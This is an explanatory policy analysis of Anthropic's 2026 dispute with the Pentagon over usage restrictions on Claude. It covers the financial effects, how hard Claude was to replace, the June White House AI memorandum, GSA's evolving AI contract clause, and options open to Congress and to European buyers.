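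Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost reported that it had risen by $10 billion in a month and that 11,900 customers were each paying more than $100,000 a year, in *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). A $2 billion loss would now be about 2.5% of annualized revenue.

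This growth shows that a fast-growing company could survive the narrower measures against it. Judge Lin suspended the widest ones after four weeks, so Anthropic never felt their full effect. The growth does not prove that refusing was good for business, because demand for AI was rising quickly and nobody can know what Anthropic would have sold without the dispute.

Some of the growth may have come from the dispute, since the user boycott of OpenAI raised Claude's ranking in Apple's App Store. It is unclear how many of the new users became paying customers or how long they kept paying. Businesses are probably less likely than individuals to choose a model because they admire its maker, and more than 100 businesses had written to Anthropic in alarm.

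A harsher penalty could still hurt Anthropic despite its size. EconoTimes reported that the company has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity, and expects to pay about half by the end of 2030. To meet these commitments, Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing for years. If a future order scared off its customers or cloud providers, the damage could go well beyond the lost sales. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand, which would cover an ordinary setback but only about a seventh of the commitments.

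#### Continued government work on Mythos

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. On April 7, about a month after the designation, the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find and fix security flaws in important software. According to the San Francisco court, Anthropic had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". According to news reports, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA had begun to deploy it.

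This work did not replace the lost revenue, because Anthropic provided resources to national security customers for free. But it showed that officials who wanted the best available tool for cyber defense were willing to overlook the dispute. A developer with a model the government badly needs can expect some agencies to resist a total ban.

That protection was limited. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to Mythos, and Hegseth celebrated by posting that he had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever", according to Fortune (2026). David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told the magazine, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk". A company that refuses the Pentagon may keep allies elsewhere in the government, but it can't count on them to prevent another order.

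### How hard was it to replace Claude?

Dropping a supplier also hurts the government, and the more it hurts, the less believable the government's threats are. Replacing Claude is slow because engineers have to disconnect it from each piece of software that uses it, and a new model has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network. The technical swap is easier. A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones".

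Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, called software changes at the department "excruciating". She said even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months".

Users also have to adjust. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and experienced users learn which answers to check. Kahn worries that they will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. She studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and expects a slightly higher risk of it early in the transition. The heaviest users, who had built their own workflows around Claude, would be most affected.

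The Pentagon has not published what the change cost, but it finished faster than Kahn's description might suggest. Fortune reported that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June. By early October, it had stopped using them. It helped that Claude, as Kahn described it in March, worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. An AI agent that carried out long tasks across many military systems would probably be harder to remove, so future suppliers may have more bargaining power than Anthropic did.

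The Pentagon is trying to prevent that. In June it announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Now that eight other companies have agreements for classified work, a refusal by any one of them would be much less disruptive. When Anthropic was the only company supplying a model for that work, it had about as much bargaining power as a supplier can have, and Hegseth punished it anyway. Its importance may even have made things worse, because the Pentagon's dependence on one company had alarmed Michael.

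The list of eight companies makes the Pentagon's position look stronger than it is, because several of them mainly provide chips or cloud services. If the military wants a leading American model, it still has only a few developers to choose from.

### Could developers refuse together?

Because there are so few developers, a joint refusal would have lowered each company's risk of losing the work or being punished. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had kept the same restrictions as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had no comparable company to give the work to. It could hardly have designated all four without cutting itself off from the best models.

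Any company in a joint refusal could gain by accepting the Pentagon's terms, and the first to accept would gain the most. xAI had signed by February 23, so a refusal by every company was impossible even before Anthropic's deadline. When Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to "stand together," xAI's decision had already made doing so much less effective. Rivals that agree to refuse a customer's terms might also face an antitrust case, although each could lawfully refuse on its own.

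Anthropic itself is reluctant to act alone when it has enough to lose. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it will not adopt the rest of its proposals for slowing AI development unless the whole industry does. It was willing to lose a $200 million agreement over two contract terms, but slowing down alone could mean losing its position among the leading developers. This suggests that companies may insist on narrow restrictions even when rivals don't, but will want rivals to be bound by the same rules before they accept restrictions that threaten their competitive position.

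Employees can make refusal more attractive because AI companies compete hard for a small number of skilled people. Employee protests helped change OpenAI's contract but did not stop Google's deal. Employees' opinions therefore add to V, by an amount that depends on whether managers believe people will leave.

### Contractors that drop Claude to be safe

Contractors can make a penalty larger by dropping a company's products more widely than the law requires. The designation still in force bars Claude only from Pentagon work. But after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome wrote that contractors could assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

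For a contractor, dropping Claude everywhere can be sensible. A contractor that keeps Claude for its other work has to separate that work from its Pentagon work, train employees on two sets of rules and answer for any mistake in its certification. A rival's model may do the job nearly as well, so the contractor may give up little by switching. Anthropic then loses all of that customer's business, including the part that officials had no power to forbid.

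Amodei assured customers in March that the designation covered only Pentagon work. He was right about the law, but contractors also want to stay on good terms with the Pentagon. Trade associations told the San Francisco court about "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", but did not say how many.

Judge Lin set aside Hegseth's secondary boycott, but contractors' caution still gives him some of its effect, and courts can't easily reverse that. If Anthropic wins its remaining case, the Pentagon will have to lift the exclusion, but a contractor that has already rebuilt its software around another model doesn't have to come back. A developer deciding whether to refuse the Pentagon should therefore expect part of the penalty to last even if it wins every lawsuit.

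Not every company that switched was being overly cautious. The partner that replaced Claude on its Food and Drug Administration contract was working for an agency that Trump's directive covered at the time. Anthropic's revenue figures also make a mass departure of customers unlikely. The effect is probably concentrated among companies that earn much of their money from the military.

### Did the pressure change Anthropic's terms?

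Anthropic kept both restrictions. On February 27, after the directives, it said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Eight months later, it was still fighting the designation in court.

Anthropic had been more flexible before the threats, when it agreed to drop most of its other limits on military use. The Pentagon got nearly everything it asked for through ordinary bargaining, backed by the prospect of more military work, and did not get the rest by threatening a designation.

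Few companies are as well placed as Anthropic to keep their restrictions. It told the San Francisco court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public's interests and its stated mission. After the IPO, the seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so investors who would rather have the Pentagon's business can't outvote them. In the rule's terms, Anthropic's V was unusually high, and it had investors willing to cover the losses.

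For a startup with one large defense customer, however, D could be the value of the entire business, and even a small chance of losing that would outweigh most principles. The startup might also lack the money for two federal lawsuits. Anthropic's example may encourage large developers with strong commercial sales, but it gives small suppliers little reassurance.

The pressure may have worked better on companies that Hegseth never threatened. The evidence is thin, because xAI signed before the directives and OpenAI announced its deal on the same day. Google is the most likely example, since it signed nearly eight weeks after the designation, on weaker terms than OpenAI's. But Google had been loosening its rules for more than a year and wanted the work, so it might have accepted the same terms if Hegseth had simply let Anthropic's contract end.

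## Is "any lawful use" becoming the rule for all government suppliers?

Hegseth's January memo made the "any lawful use" clause a standing rule for the Pentagon's AI contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, proposed a stronger version in March 2026 but dropped it in June. The White House also issued a policy in June for companies that supply AI to the military and intelligence agencies. It deals mainly with whether a supplier can switch off or alter a system, and much less with how the government may use one.

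### The White House memorandum

On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. He named no company, but experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) agreed that the dispute with Anthropic had shaped the memorandum. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said there was "no other interpretation".

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems. All of them must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on. They must also bring in models from several suppliers.

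If a company has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts, including its work as a subcontractor, as far as the law allows. They can do so for default, meaning the company broke the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense linked these exceptions to the National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Mythos model.

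Breaking Defense also described the memorandum as an order to drop any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. That goes further than the text, which does not contain the phrase "any lawful use" or forbid usage policies. The word "repeatedly" suggests that one refusal is not enough to end a contract. But switching systems off is not the only ground for ending one. Trump also banned developing AI that would "embed ideological bias", and Hegseth had already complained about Anthropic's ideology. An official who disliked a company's values could try to use that ban against it.

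Experts disagreed about what the memorandum would mean for Anthropic. Shanahan thought it came too late to affect the lawsuits, but that if the administration lost, the memorandum might give it a "do-over" by letting it cancel Anthropic's contracts again on new grounds. Tillipman, the procurement law expert, thought that was unlikely. She thought the White House was preparing for its next dispute with a supplier and trying to depend less on any single one. According to The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's reporting, some officials hoped the memorandum would give the Pentagon political cover to quietly back down. The Pentagon did not back down, and government lawyers kept defending the designation in court.

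### What can suppliers keep under the memorandum?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* separates two questions in the Anthropic dispute: "who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do". The rule against disabling systems settles the question of control.

Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon seems to have already met the new standard on control, since the company could not shut Claude down or change it once the military had it. The government could argue that a right to sue or to stop supplying new models is also a way to "prevent use", but that is a strained reading of the phrase.

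OpenAI may have a bigger problem, because the safeguards it says it runs in the cloud can block requests, which gives it the ability to prevent use. OpenAI can reply that the Pentagon knew about the safeguards and accepted them. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether the words about government approval apply to everything on the list or only to "materially modify". The Council on Foreign Relations reads them as applying to the whole list, which would let a supplier keep any safeguard the government has approved.

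Refusals that come from a model's training are harder to classify. The memorandum calls for "steerable" AI, meaning that someone can shape its behavior to pursue given objectives. A model that keeps refusing a lawful task might not count as steerable, even if its developer never intervenes after delivery.

Trump's national security memorandum gives suppliers little to rely on regarding lawful use. It prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but Amodei was worried about legal surveillance. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

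Trump told Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days. Mike Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, found "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum as a whole and thought it sensible to update the directive as technology changes. Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping rewrite. The directive matters particularly to OpenAI, whose contract limit on autonomous weapons depends on Pentagon policy and would probably loosen if the directive did.

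Individual contracts will determine how much of this applies to suppliers. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, said the memorandum guides the officials who negotiate, but "it depends on the contract you write". Tillipman expected the government to seek an easier way to remove contractors and subcontractors, and said she was "waiting to see what that looks like in a clause".

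### The civilian clause

GSA had already proposed such a clause on March 6, three days after Hegseth designated Anthropic. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to give the government an irrevocable license to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the AI also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies." The clause would have overridden any usage policy that conflicted with it.

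GSA added that developers would not have to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer could therefore probably have left the model's trained refusals in place, though it would have had to turn off filters that enforced its own policies. An agency and a supplier could also agree to change the license for a particular order, so a company could in principle have kept a restriction, but only by persuading its customers one order at a time.

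The draft and the objections to it covered far more than usage policies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, wanted GSA to exclude AI that plays only an incidental or supporting role in a contract, and it objected to the ban on AI components from foreign companies (CGP, 2026). The trade associations TechNet and the Professional Services Council also sent comments.

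GSA published a much narrower draft on June 17. It would let the government use a model only for the purposes and work described in the particular contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also dropped the rule against refusals, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

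| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Permitted use | "any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and scope of the contract | No reported change |
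| Refusals based on company policy | Forbidden | Rule dropped | No reported change |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models | New exceptions for fully open models and other open-source parts |
| Political content | No intentional "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Unbiased AI principles" kept | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until performance problems are fixed | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |

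The Professional Services Council welcomed the narrower license in its August comments but still wanted GSA to phase in the clause and reduce the paperwork (PSC, 2026). By then, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were mostly disputing other matters, such as open-source AI and the rules on bias (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

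GSA announced the final version on September 28 as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) does not list the broad license among the changes since June. The clause still overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But if the license covers only the work in the contract, a usage policy that bans other uses does not conflict with it. A supplier should therefore be able to sell a model for processing benefit claims and still forbid its use for mass surveillance.

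The clause is not yet permanent. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, but has given no dates. For now the clause is a deviation, which GSA can rescind more easily than a finished regulation, so a later administrator could propose the March license again.

GSA's dealings with Anthropic also suggest that civilian agencies do not insist on unrestricted use. GSA suspended Anthropic's models in February on Trump's instructions. On October 27, it announced an expanded agreement that gives federal agencies 40% off Claude's usage-based prices, with no minimum purchase, as Wilkinson reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Judge Lin's August ruling made the new agreement possible but did not require GSA to buy.

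### How does a general clause differ from a punishment?

When a clause is in every contract, a company can read it before deciding whether to bid. If the company declines, it loses that sale but keeps its reputation and its other customers. Much of the case against the Pentagon would not apply to such a clause. Lin objected that officials had singled out Anthropic for its speech and had not heard its side first, but a term applied to all bidders, whatever they have said in public, is hard to describe as retaliation.

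A general clause also gives suppliers a reason to oppose it together. Anthropic's designation gave rivals a chance to take its place, but no company could gain much by staying silent when GSA proposed the same terms for everyone. GSA's license lasted little more than three months. Crowell & Moring reported that GSA revised the draft after "substantial pushback from industry", though the companies had so many complaints that it is unclear how much the license itself mattered.

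But declining to bid can be expensive. Many companies sell to civilian agencies through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts with terms negotiated in advance. GSA can add a clause to all of these contracts at once. In April, the law firm Bradley (2026) warned existing contract holders that they would have 60 days to accept the AI clause or risk losing their contracts. These companies did not know the terms when they first bid, and they could lose work unrelated to AI if they refuse them. GSA scheduled the final clause for the November 6 update to these contracts.

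The clause can also affect companies that never bid. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on another company's model, which the seller uses under standard online terms it cannot negotiate. Under the March draft, the seller would have been responsible for the model developer's compliance with every provision. If the developer's usage policy conflicted with the clause, the seller would have had to find another model or leave the federal market.

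The developer would then lose a customer without ever having dealt with the government. If enough customers left for that reason, the developer might loosen its policy for everyone. GSA's final clause still requires contractors to pass terms down, but only to subcontractors that handle government data. That would usually include a developer that runs the model on its own servers. Since June, however, those terms have mostly concerned data protection, so they put much less pressure on usage policies.

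The Pentagon is a large buyer, and its "any lawful use" term is broad. A developer that rejects the term gives up direct sales to the Pentagon and may also lose sales through contractors that need a model the military can use freely. A large company can afford to lose those sales, but a small defense supplier may not be able to.

Officials can also use a general clause to punish a company if they have enough discretion in applying it. GSA may now suspend a model at any time and may test it for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause does not explain. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worried that officials could label some content ideological to justify rejecting a company, as Will reported in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor",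 but he saw less room for political abuse than in earlier drafts. The White House memorandum gives officials similar discretion to decide what counts as a "pattern of conduct". A company excluded under either rule could at least point to a published standard, but it might struggle to prove that officials had applied the standard to it more strictly than to others.

### What could Congress change?

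Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law is the main limit on what the military does with AI, so Congress has more influence over these contracts than suppliers do. When Google signed its classified agreement in April, Axios reported that Congress had stalled on military AI.

Lawmakers could address the designations or the uses themselves. To protect suppliers, they could amend Section 4713 so that "manipulate" covers only deceptive or hostile acts. That would turn Judge Henderson's dissent into law and make it much harder to designate a company for openly enforcing its terms. But the Pentagon could still demand the "any lawful use" clause and refuse to buy from anyone who rejected it.

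Congress could require agencies to get a warrant before they buy or search records of Americans' movements and web browsing. Contracts that permit "any lawful use" would then no longer allow agencies to do this without a warrant, even if the supplier had asked for no limits. The Pentagon's defenders say that elected officials should set the rules, so they would have little ground to object to Congress setting this one, even if they disagreed with the limit.

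Congress created Section 3252 through an annual defense authorization bill, and the next one, for fiscal 2027, is a natural place for either change. But a surveillance limit written only for the Pentagon would not bind civilian agencies such as the border patrol.

### Would a European supplier face the same demand?

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A European company that refused a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract, as Constantin explains in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). She argues that the dispute could not take the same form in Europe because there would be "no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to".

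The two systems are similar in that Anthropic's restrictions also rested only on a contract. They differ in that American law gives the Pentagon a special power to exclude a supplier and lets courts review how it uses that power. Constantin's comparison concerns EU law, however, and national governments in Europe have their own security and purchasing rules. A defense ministry could require suppliers to allow any lawful use, and a supplier that disagreed would have to negotiate or give up the sale.

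A European ministry could copy Trump's rule that suppliers must not disable a system in use, but an American supplier would still have to obey an order from Washington, as Anthropic did when the June export controls took effect. The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set "sovereignty" requirements for cloud companies that sell to public bodies, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*.
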